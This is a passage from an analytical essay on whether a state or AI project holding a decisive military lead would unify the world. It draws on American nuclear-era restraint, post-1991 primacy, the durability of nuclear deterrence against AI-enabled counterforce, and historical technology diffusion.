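Some of the most prominent calls for preventive war came after the Soviet bomb test of August 1949, which ended the American nuclear monopoly. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel co-operation for peace. Within days Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman told the country on the radio that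 preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

### Why the United States did not attack

*NSC 68* makes the fullest official case against preventive war. Paul Nitze and other officials wrote this secret National Security Council policy paper in early 1950. They considered war as one of four possible courses and recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength instead.

Nitze's group doubted that an attack would work. The United States could strike a powerful blow with atomic weapons, but the group did not expect the Kremlin to surrender and thought its armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. In a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, the group reported the Joint Chiefs' view that in 1950 the Soviet Union could overrun western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. A long war would then wreck the countries the United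 States most wanted to protect.

The officials also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be morally corrosive for Americans. Many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. A military victory might therefore leave the United States little closer to winning its contest with communism. They did not rule out striking first if the Soviet Union was about to attack.

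The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the first three years of the monopoly, but the shortage was partly a choice. In July 1945 Groves expected to be making seven bombs a month by December. At that rate the United States would have had more than 300 by August 1949. According to the Department of Energy, it made seven in all of 1946 and four in 1947. Reactor trouble and the departure of scientists at the end of the war explain part of the shortfall. But *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995) dates the decision to develop a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, and a government that meant to rule the world with its monopoly would surely have made that decision sooner.

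The United States also held back after its shortage of nuclear weapons ended. By 1954 it had 1,703 of them and was adding hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. In 1953 President Eisenhower had wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate against Europe with its own nuclear weapons, so he had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint.

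Fear of losing Europe was probably the main reason the United States did not start a preventive war while it had a nuclear monopoly. Soviet armies threatened the continent much as nuclear retaliation did later, and bombing Soviet cities would not have stopped them at once. A preventive war might therefore have led to Soviet domination of Europe and Asia, which the National Security Council considered unacceptable.

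Truman's government had a moral objection to starting a war, but not to killing civilians, since it had destroyed two Japanese cities and had plans to bomb 70 Soviet ones if war came. The moral objection seems to have been real, but the practical arguments all weighed against starting a war too, so it is hard to say what Truman would have done if Harmon had promised him a quick and easy victory.

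Domestic politics would have made such a war difficult in any case. American soldiers overseas protested in January 1946 because they were not going home fast enough. Congress, which controlled spending and had the power to declare war, wanted lower taxes and a smaller army.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists more general reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. Each further gain may be worth less to it than the last, so it has little reason to risk what it has. It may follow rules instead of always choosing the option that promises the most. It may be confused or uncertain, its members may fail to act together, and a takeover has drawbacks.

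Most of these limits applied in Washington. Truman did not receive a full account of the stockpile until April 1947, and it shocked him. The air force and the Atomic Energy Commission quarrelled over who should hold the bombs. KatjaGrace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group within it would have found it hard to do so. Bostrom thinks an artificial superintelligence would be less subject to such limits and so more likely to form a singleton. If he is right, American restraint is poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

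### Did the bomb win concessions?

Russell's plan needed the Soviet Union to yield to a threat. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used threats to demand that another change its behaviour. Nuclear states got their way about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), they argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for extracting concessions. Few governments believe that a state would use nuclear weapons for a modest gain, since doing so would outrage other countries and drive some to build their own. The weapons are also of little use for seizing territory that the attacker wants intact.

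The 20 per cent figure may be too low. Countries that fear a nuclear power may give way before it threatens them, leaving only the more stubborn countries in the data.

Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, reached a different result in a 2013 article on crises between nuclear-armed states. He reported that the side with more warheads achieved its basic aims 54 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the side with fewer. He reasons that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis. He studied only 20 crises and counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so the results are not independent. The United States was also often the stronger side, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its arsenal from its other advantages.

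Both findings could be true. Kroenig counts a state that successfully defends the existing situation as a winner, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. A large arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it take more.

Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers, so they cannot show what a nuclear monopoly achieves. The United States had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but the record of what it achieved with it is thin. Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, he sent B-29s to Britain, though they were non-nuclear aircraft, according to *Making the H-Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bomb may be part of the reason Stalin did not shoot down the planes supplying the city. He lifted the blockade after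 eleven months, when the airlift had made it pointless. During the American monopoly, he also put communist governments in power across eastern Europe.

None of these disputes involved a demand as large as Russell's. A government that will not abandon a blockade under nuclear threat is even less likely to give up its independence.

### American primacy after 1991

The second American lead was broader. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) reports that in 2006 the United States accounted for about a quarter of the world economy and 46 per cent of world military spending. It spent 529 billion dollars, while China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain together spent 277 billion. China and Russia, the only two of those six that were not American allies, spent only 84 billion between them. The United States could easily afford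 its military spending, which took 4 per cent of national income, compared with nearly 10 per cent at the height of the Cold War. It was also the only country that could send large forces anywhere in the world.

A Pentagon planning document that leaked in 1992 made preventing the rise of a new rival the first objective of American strategy. The idea resembles what Bostrom's leader does to stay ahead. The administration softened the text after an outcry, and in practice the United States pursued this objective mainly by maintaining its alliances and armed forces. It did not stop China from growing, and in 2001 it supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

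The United States also did not try to annex other countries. Ikenberry and colleagues observe that scholars set this possibility aside because large-scale conquest seemed to have no plausible use in an age of nuclear weapons and global trade. Gilpin similarly held that industrial states have less to gain from land. The United States may therefore have held back because conquest was not worth the effort and risk, and better technology could change that.

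The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance would be durable and peaceful. Waltz's theory predicts that other states will balance against the leader, but Wohlforth thought the American lead was already too large for them to try. Several major powers would have to overcome the free-rider problem and stay united at great expense. Geography made this harder because China, Russia, Japan and India are close to one another, while the United States is across an ocean. Any of them that armed against the United States would frighten its neighbours first and push them towards the American side.

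This explains the absence of a military coalition in the 1990s better than Waltz does, but it doesn't show that the others accepted American leadership. Stephen Walt, whose view Ikenberry and colleagues summarise, argued that medium-sized powers had less reason to defer to Washington once the Soviet threat had gone. In 2003 France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, and the parliament of Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let American troops attack from its territory. The United States was stronger than in the Cold War but perhaps had less influence over its allies. By the definitions used here, it was the only great power but fell well short of global hegemony.

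Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, agrees that the American advantage could last but denies that it brings peace. In his account, nuclear weapons make the other major powers secure enough that they don't need to match the leader's military power. Weaker states without nuclear weapons have no rival superpower to protect them, so they may defy the leader or seek nuclear weapons, and the leader may attack them for it. In an earlier article, he found that the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War.

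The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan fit this account. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, and an American official governed Iraq for a little over a year before handing power to Iraqis. American troops left at the end of 2011 and returned in 2014 at the Iraqi government's request. In Afghanistan the United States spent twenty years supporting a government that collapsed as American troops withdrew in 2021. The United States could overthrow weak governments, but it did not want to rule the countries permanently and struggled to create governments that would last.

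Monteiro also thinks the United States can keep its military lead only by accommodating the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. Trying to hold back a rival's economy gives that rival a reason to arm. This advice suits a leader whose rivals can already defend themselves. Bostrom's leader instead blocks any technology that could threaten it, and it would have to act before its rivals could defend themselves.

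In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist John Ikenberry argued that a state which emerges from a great war far stronger than the others has reason to restrain itself. The weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they may resist it, and forcing them to comply takes a lot of resources. The leader can reassure them through institutions that bind it to rules and give them a voice, as the United States did after 1945 with NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. It gives up some freedom of action in return for their co-operation and for rules that may go on serving its interests after its lead has shrunk.

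Ikenberry and Powell both start from a leading state's worry that its lead will fade, but they predict opposite outcomes. In Powell's model, the leader fights because the others cannot credibly promise to respect its interests later. Ikenberry thinks institutions can make such promises believable enough, at least among democracies. As members build habits, laws and industries around an institution, breaking with it becomes harder.

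But institutions cannot bind a very powerful member that no longer wants them. The United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval in 2003, and in 2025 it announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and, for the second time, from the Paris climate agreement. Robert Jervis, as Ikenberry and colleagues also report, expected a single great power to become restless because nothing holds it back and its fears grow with its interests. The United States stayed in NATO and kept its bases in Europe and Asia, but it ignored rules that stood in the way of something it badly wanted.

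### Is the world still unipolar?

By 2026 scholars no longer agreed that there was only one great power. John Mearsheimer wrote in 2019 that the world was becoming multipolar. In 2023 Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks answered that the United States' lead had shrunk but was still safe over China and large over everyone else. In a 2026 book, Randall Schweller describes the system as "unbalanced bipolarity", with China as the weaker of two great powers, much as the Soviet Union was between 1945 and 1970.

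How close China has come to matching the United States depends on the measure. In 2006 China's economy was one-fifth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but more than two-fifths after adjusting for price differences. By 2024 it was nearly two-thirds the size at market rates and larger than America's after the adjustment. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while adjusted figures are a better guide to how many soldiers and ships it can pay for at home. Wohlforth and Brooks give more weight to advanced technology and the ability to fight far away, where the United States has a greater advantage.

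Whether the world is still called unipolar makes little difference to the claim about world government. Even those who think it is unipolar agree that the American lead was larger twenty years ago, and the United States did not use that lead to bring other countries under its rule.

### Were these leads decisive?

A defender of the claim can reply that neither lead was large enough. Harmon's estimates suggest that the arsenal of 1949 fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and after 1991 Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the defender with less evidence from history, because no country has ever held a lead that clearly meets the definition.

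How much we can learn from the American lead of 1945 to 1949 depends on how likely it was to be decisive. For a rough calculation, suppose there is an even chance that a decisive lead produces world unification nine times in ten or that it never does. If the American lead had a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, the absence of a world government afterwards lowers the probability of the first possibility only to about 48 per cent. If the lead had a 50 per cent chance of being decisive, that probability falls to about 35 per cent.

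The lower estimate seems right for the bombs the United States had, but less clearly right for those it could have built. A government bent on world rule might have kept a large army and had several hundred bombs ready by 1949, and it would also have known how many it had. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence that a country would leave a decisive lead unused, but stronger evidence that a country can have the chance to pursue such a lead and not try very hard.

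American primacy after 1991 is weaker evidence about conquest, since conquering Russia was never a serious possibility. It is better evidence about whether a leading country tries to keep others from catching up. In 1991 China's economy was about one-sixteenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and the United States could have restricted China's trade and access to technology long before it became a rival. Few American leaders thought China threatening enough to justify the cost. A leading country that expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon within a few years might decide the cost was justified.

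Both cases also involve the same democracy, and Stalin might have used a four-year monopoly differently. But under the strong version of the claim, the leader's intentions make no difference. And when the United States let its monopoly end, no other, more ruthless power gained one in its place. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, Britain, France and China followed within fifteen years, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

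## Can nuclear weapons protect a weaker state from a far more advanced one?

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny fraction of its wealth. Before 1945, a country in that position could not have held off a determined great power without another great power's help. North Korea can today, because an invader would have to expect nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, uses this example in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks that the United States' thousands of additional warheads have not made an invasion any more feasible or given Washington much power over how the Kim government behaves.

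In the 1980s, the American political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz developed the theory of the nuclear revolution. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that an army once had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the people behind it, but a state with nuclear missiles can destroy cities even after losing every battle. If that state can still retaliate after a first strike, conquering it is dangerous even for an opponent with better tanks, drones or factories. Waltz concluded that a small nuclear force is enough to deter attack, provided no attacker can be confident of destroying all of it.

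Nuclear states can still threaten and fight one another. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state best when its survival is at stake, as it would be if another power tried to rule it, and are less useful in a dispute over an island.

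Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that rely on a nuclear ally must trust it to risk its own cities for theirs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with such a lead might control most of the world's countries and still have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals alone, so the world would not have a single government.

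### Silos, trucks and submarines

A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. Rivals know where it is, so its safety depends on the strength of the concrete and on how far enemy warheads tend to miss. More accurate missiles therefore make silos more vulnerable. But silo-based missiles react faster and have more reliable communications than any other nuclear force, so they may be launched before an attack lands.

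Mobile launchers, which Russia and China put on large trucks, are easy to destroy but hard to find. They become vulnerable when an enemy can watch wide areas continuously, or when it attacks before they have left their bases. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, but they too are fragile once found, and losing one means losing many warheads. Getting orders to a submarine at sea is also harder than getting them to a silo.

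A state with several kinds of nuclear force is harder to disarm because each kind has different weaknesses. More accurate missiles do not help an attacker find submarines, and better sonar does not help it destroy silos. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American silos, a danger they called the window of vulnerability. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, notes that the American forces remaining after such an attack could have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value.

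The pessimists replied that a president who had lost the only missiles able to hit Soviet silos might not retaliate against Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities. This is a fair point, since a second strike requires the will to retaliate as well as surviving weapons. But an attacker that counted on its victim not to retaliate would be risking its own cities.

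### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a state has 200 weapons, and an attacker has a 0.98 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. The attacker would need about a 0.9965 chance of destroying each weapon to have an even chance of destroying all 200, because 0.9965²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5.

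| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.98 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.9965 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the expected survivors and will still probably face retaliation.

Missile defence can be valuable to a state that strikes first, even if it would fail badly against a full attack. A system that stops each incoming missile with a probability of 0.8 would let about 40 through if the weaker state fired all 200. But after a first strike that destroys each weapon with a probability of 0.98, each weapon has only a 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 chance of surviving and then getting through. The chance that none gets through is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent.

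All these figures assume that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose instead that the state puts its 200 weapons on four submarines, and the attacker has a 0.98 chance of sinking each one. The average number of surviving weapons is still four, but the chance that none survives is now 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent. The chance that at least one weapon survives therefore depends much more on the number of separate targets than on the number of warheads.

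Weapons in different places can also depend on the same command links. If an attacker stops orders from getting through, weapons that survive intact may never launch. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of this, and that otherwise the attacker destroys each weapon independently with a probability of 0.98, as before. The chance of no retaliation is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.116,

or nearly 12 per cent instead of 2. The chance that any particular weapon is out of action has barely changed, from 0.98 to 0.982. Someone who treated the weapons as independent and calculated 0.982²⁰⁰ would get less than 3 per cent and so greatly underrate the danger. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, recent technological change has made command and communication systems especially vulnerable.

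The attacker's forces can have a common weakness too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all its missiles share an undiscovered fault bad enough to let some of the 200 weapons survive, its chance of destroying all 200 cannot exceed 90 per cent.

### The case that the protection is weakening

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear deterrence depended for decades on disarming strikes being impossible, and that technology is making them possible. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

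The tenfold improvement cuts the number of warheads needed against a force of 200 silos by a factor of about 25. If each warhead has a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needs 74 per silo, or 14,800 in all, to have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. At 90 per cent, it needs three per silo, or 600. This assumes that warheads miss independently, which would not be true if the missiles shared a fault. Even so, an attack on the whole force, which would have been absurd in 1985, had become imaginable a generation later.

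Lieber and Press are more cautious about whether hiding weapons keeps them safe. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press also report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

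They expect the strongest countries to still be able to keep forces that can survive an attack, but weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. This matters for whether one power could rule the world, because all of its rivals would be weaker than it. A country with a few dozen missiles, no submarines on patrol and no early-warning satellites could lose its protection long before Russia did.

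Later writers think that AI could turn this gradual erosion into a collapse. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this forecast in *Against racing to AGI* as the core of the case for racing to build such AI, but they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

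Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for a lead that also overturns the nuclear balance. They suggest that AI might reveal submarines in a "transparent ocean", pinpoint mobile launchers or make missile defence work. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though tens of thousands of local allies also fought for Cortés. Their main point, which does not depend on this comparison, is that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so a rival could not just prepare for one particular weapon.

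*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), offers a thought experiment, not a forecast, about what faster research could mean. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve new missile submarines to serve for decades. In this scenario, before the last one first went on patrol, undersea sensing would be fifty years past the level its designers had to plan for at the end of its life. The thought experiment assumes that a century of progress is possible, but the properties of seawater may limit what any sensor can do.

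The most detailed argument is in Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that to disarm a nuclear state, an attacker must prevent the victim from launching on warning, find and sink its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the reluctance of the attacker's own leaders to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept attackers from meeting these requirements. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors goes bankrupt first, but if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the side building missiles would go bankrupt first.

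Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost pays for mental work. The evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold reduction would also require direct costs to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale suggests they might fall a long way, because they include engineers' time and overpriced components. But these interceptors would be made in the tens of thousands, so research would be a smaller share of their cost and automating it would save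 proportionately less.

Greater accuracy might also weaken the moral objection to a first strike. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. Governments have started wars that they expected to kill tens of thousands.

### What stands in the way

The security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, partly because submarines carrying nuclear weapons are so hard to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, they explain that radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the water distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI can combine faint signals from many sensors, but an attacker would need sensors across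 an enormous area, including waters that its rival can defend. It would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Pimpale's proposals show how hard this is. They rely on satellites that detect submarines by radar or laser, but the radar works only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather. Neither could follow a submarine continuously, so Pimpale adds a fleet of underwater drones to do that. Each addition makes the plan more technically plausible but also adds another system that has to work when the plan is carried out.

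Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all this sensor data may be a problem no computer could solve, however advanced. Winter-Levy is right to hesitate to go that far, because a problem can be unsolvable in general while good approximations work in most actual cases. The stronger argument is that the other side will deliberately make its own case hard to solve.

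A state has many cheap ways to hide its missiles. Mobile launchers can move at night, under netting or among decoys. China has been digging large numbers of new silos, and according to War on the Rocks, Jeffrey Lewis and James Acton think it may be setting up a shell game, with a few missiles hidden among many silos. If 20 missiles are hidden among 200 silos, an attacker with 600 warheads can send three to each silo. If each warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying the silo it hits, the attacker's chance of destroying all 20 missiles is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent. With 600 silos, it can send only one warhead to each, and its chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. The defender gains this protection by digging more silos, without building more missiles or matching the attacker's AI. It works only while the attacker cannot tell which silos are empty.

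AI may help with deception as much as with detection. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, describes underwater drones that could imitate a missile submarine, and false images that could corrupt an enemy's satellite data. A country far behind in AI would gain less from these methods than the leading country would, but its task is easier because it needs only a few of the attacker's thousands of judgements to be wrong.

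Decoys cause similar trouble for missile defence. At the prices Pimpale hopes for, an interceptor costs 100,000 dollars and a missile costs 1 million. Adding ten decoys at 10,000 dollars each raises the cost of the missile to 1.1 million. A defender that cannot tell warheads from decoys needs eleven interceptors, which also cost 1.1 million. The decoys therefore remove the defender's tenfold cost advantage, unless AI can pick out the real warhead.

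Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite estimates of about 3.5 trillion dollars over twenty years for a shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

Cyber operations are harder to judge, because governments keep their weaknesses and defences secret. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. AI is already very good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale expects cyberattacks to confuse or delay a victim's response. Fearon replies that states can disconnect their launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks and give senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. Properly random codes that are used only once cannot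 be broken by calculation, even with a better AI, but this defence still depends on the people who handle the codes.

States have also prepared for the loss of their command links. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after the leadership was dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. In the earlier calculation, surviving weapons never launched if the links were lost. With arrangements like these, they might, so cutting the links would gain the attacker much less.

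The last resort is launch on warning: firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. If the warning arrives in time, the attacker's accuracy doesn't matter, but the state could also launch by mistake. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one over thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt their second strike to be more likely than those that trust it to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A weaker state can thus keep its independence, but the risk that it accidentally destroys itself and its rival accumulates over time.

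Most of these countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends on whether the leader's capabilities grow faster than its rivals can respond. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up years before the system was complete, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyses data the leader already collects. Winter-Levy thinks the software improvement is more likely to give the leader a real, if temporary, opportunity to attack. The leader would also have had less time to check the software's results.

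### What the leader would have to know

The leading state could have every weapon needed for a disarming attack and still lack good grounds for ordering one. It would first have to know how many nuclear weapons its rival has. Suppose its forces are certain to destroy all 200 that it has found, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has hidden another. The chance of complete success then cannot exceed 95 per cent, however good its missiles are. A search that finds no more weapons is reassuring only if the leading state knows how well the search works against a rival trying to hide them.

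The leader would also have to know how reliable its own forces are, to a precision that testing can hardly provide. An even chance of destroying all 200 weapons requires a success rate of about 0.9965 for each. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that high, the leader would need about 860 realistic trials in a row without a failure. It can test missiles on a range, but it cannot rehearse sinking a rival's submarines or try out malicious software on the rival's real command network without risking war. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of untested steps. Simulations would help, but they depend on the designer's assumptions about the enemy, and one wrong assumption could affect every part of the attack.

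An AI that reported a 99 per cent chance of success would therefore have to persuade a president who could not check the figure. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept it without question. An excellent record in other kinds of prediction would be some reason to trust the AI, but it would not have earned that record against an opponent that had spent years preparing to deceive it.

How sure the leader needs to be depends on how much damage it would accept. If it thought retaliation would be nine times as bad as successful disarmament would be good, it would need at least a 90 per cent chance of success, which requires about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. Most academic theorists of deterrence hold that even a few surviving weapons would make victory meaningless. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the ground that losing two cities is very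 different from losing twenty. A leader who took that view might attack even if it expected four weapons to survive, though in the original example it would also have to accept about a 5 per cent chance that eight or more would.

Finally, the leader would have to know what its rival would do in the minutes before the attack arrived and in the hours after. The rival might launch on warning, or its submarine captains might already have orders to retaliate. Its response would depend on secret orders and on people's decisions, some of which may not be made until the attack is under way.

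A leader might hope to avoid these uncertainties by threatening an attack instead of carrying one out. Pimpale expects a state that could disarm its rivals to have enormous bargaining power even if it never used a nuclear weapon. But the threat would work only if the rival believed its weapons could not survive an attack, and neither side could test that. If the leader tried to prove it by showing which submarines it had found, the rival would move them and the leader would lose its advantage.

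## How long do technological leads last?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to decide the future by itself. According to KatjaGrace's summary, he gives examples of past technology races in which the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. A lead of that length could be decisive or trivial, depending on how fast capability grows while it lasts.

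Suppose one project is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. A six-month lead can therefore mean a large gap in capability even if neither project makes a sudden jump.

The 64-fold advantage lasts only while the monthly doubling continues. If the leader reached a limit and stopped improving, its rival would catch up six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or find a way to hold the rival back.

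It is hard to say how big an advantage wins a war. In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a 20-to-30-year lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition routed it in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only 292 people. If AI made military research 40 times as fast, 20 years of progress would take six months.

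But that progress would consist of designs, and the leader would still have to build the weapons. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons did so much damage in the Gulf War partly because Iraqi troops prepared poor positions and made basic mistakes. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power after it won.

A rival that can see what the leader is doing may catch up sooner. Bostrom suggests that even a project that closely monitored the leader would need months to switch to the leader's approach. Larks, commenting on KatjaGrace's guide, asks why a government that had obtained the leader's code could not just run it. Another commenter, DanielFilan, answers that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be suited to different hardware from its own.

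### Why technologies usually spread

In a reply to Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or alliance during a war. He also argues that a small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group also has a reason to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

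In 2014, Christiano estimated that a project with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion project, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world. It might only need to defeat the main armies, or it could steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's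 resources might end up with 90 per cent.

AI projects have also become much larger since 2014. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts private American investment in AI at 285.9 billion dollars. A project with a tenth of that would have to grow about 350-fold to reach 10 trillion dollars, and one with all of it would have to grow only 35-fold. Christiano's argument is still good against a small secret team, but much weaker against a large country that pools its AI companies.

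Kokotajlo makes a different objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepts that progress may be gradual but argues that a decisive lead is still possible. The doubling example supports him, since the leader gets 64 times ahead without any sudden jump in progress. But this holds only if the rival stays six months behind. If faster progress also makes copying faster, the lag might shrink to a few weeks, which would reduce the leader's advantage.

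### How quickly weapons have spread

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and six weeks after the United States did. It tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. All three intervals fall within Bostrom's range.

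Spies helped shorten the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, and in July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date. A leading power that plans to act before its rival catches up could easily overestimate its lead in the same way.

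The American lead in nuclear stockpile size lasted much longer, until the late 1970s, almost thirty years after the first Soviet test. But the Soviets did not need to match the American stockpile to make an attack dangerous, so the shorter interval is better evidence of whether the United States could have ruled the Soviet Union.

Some weapons spread more slowly than the atomic bomb did. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz attributes the differences to how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits spreads slowly and favours rich states. One that requires a new kind of organisation may favour newcomers, because established forces have careers and traditions built around the old way of fighting.

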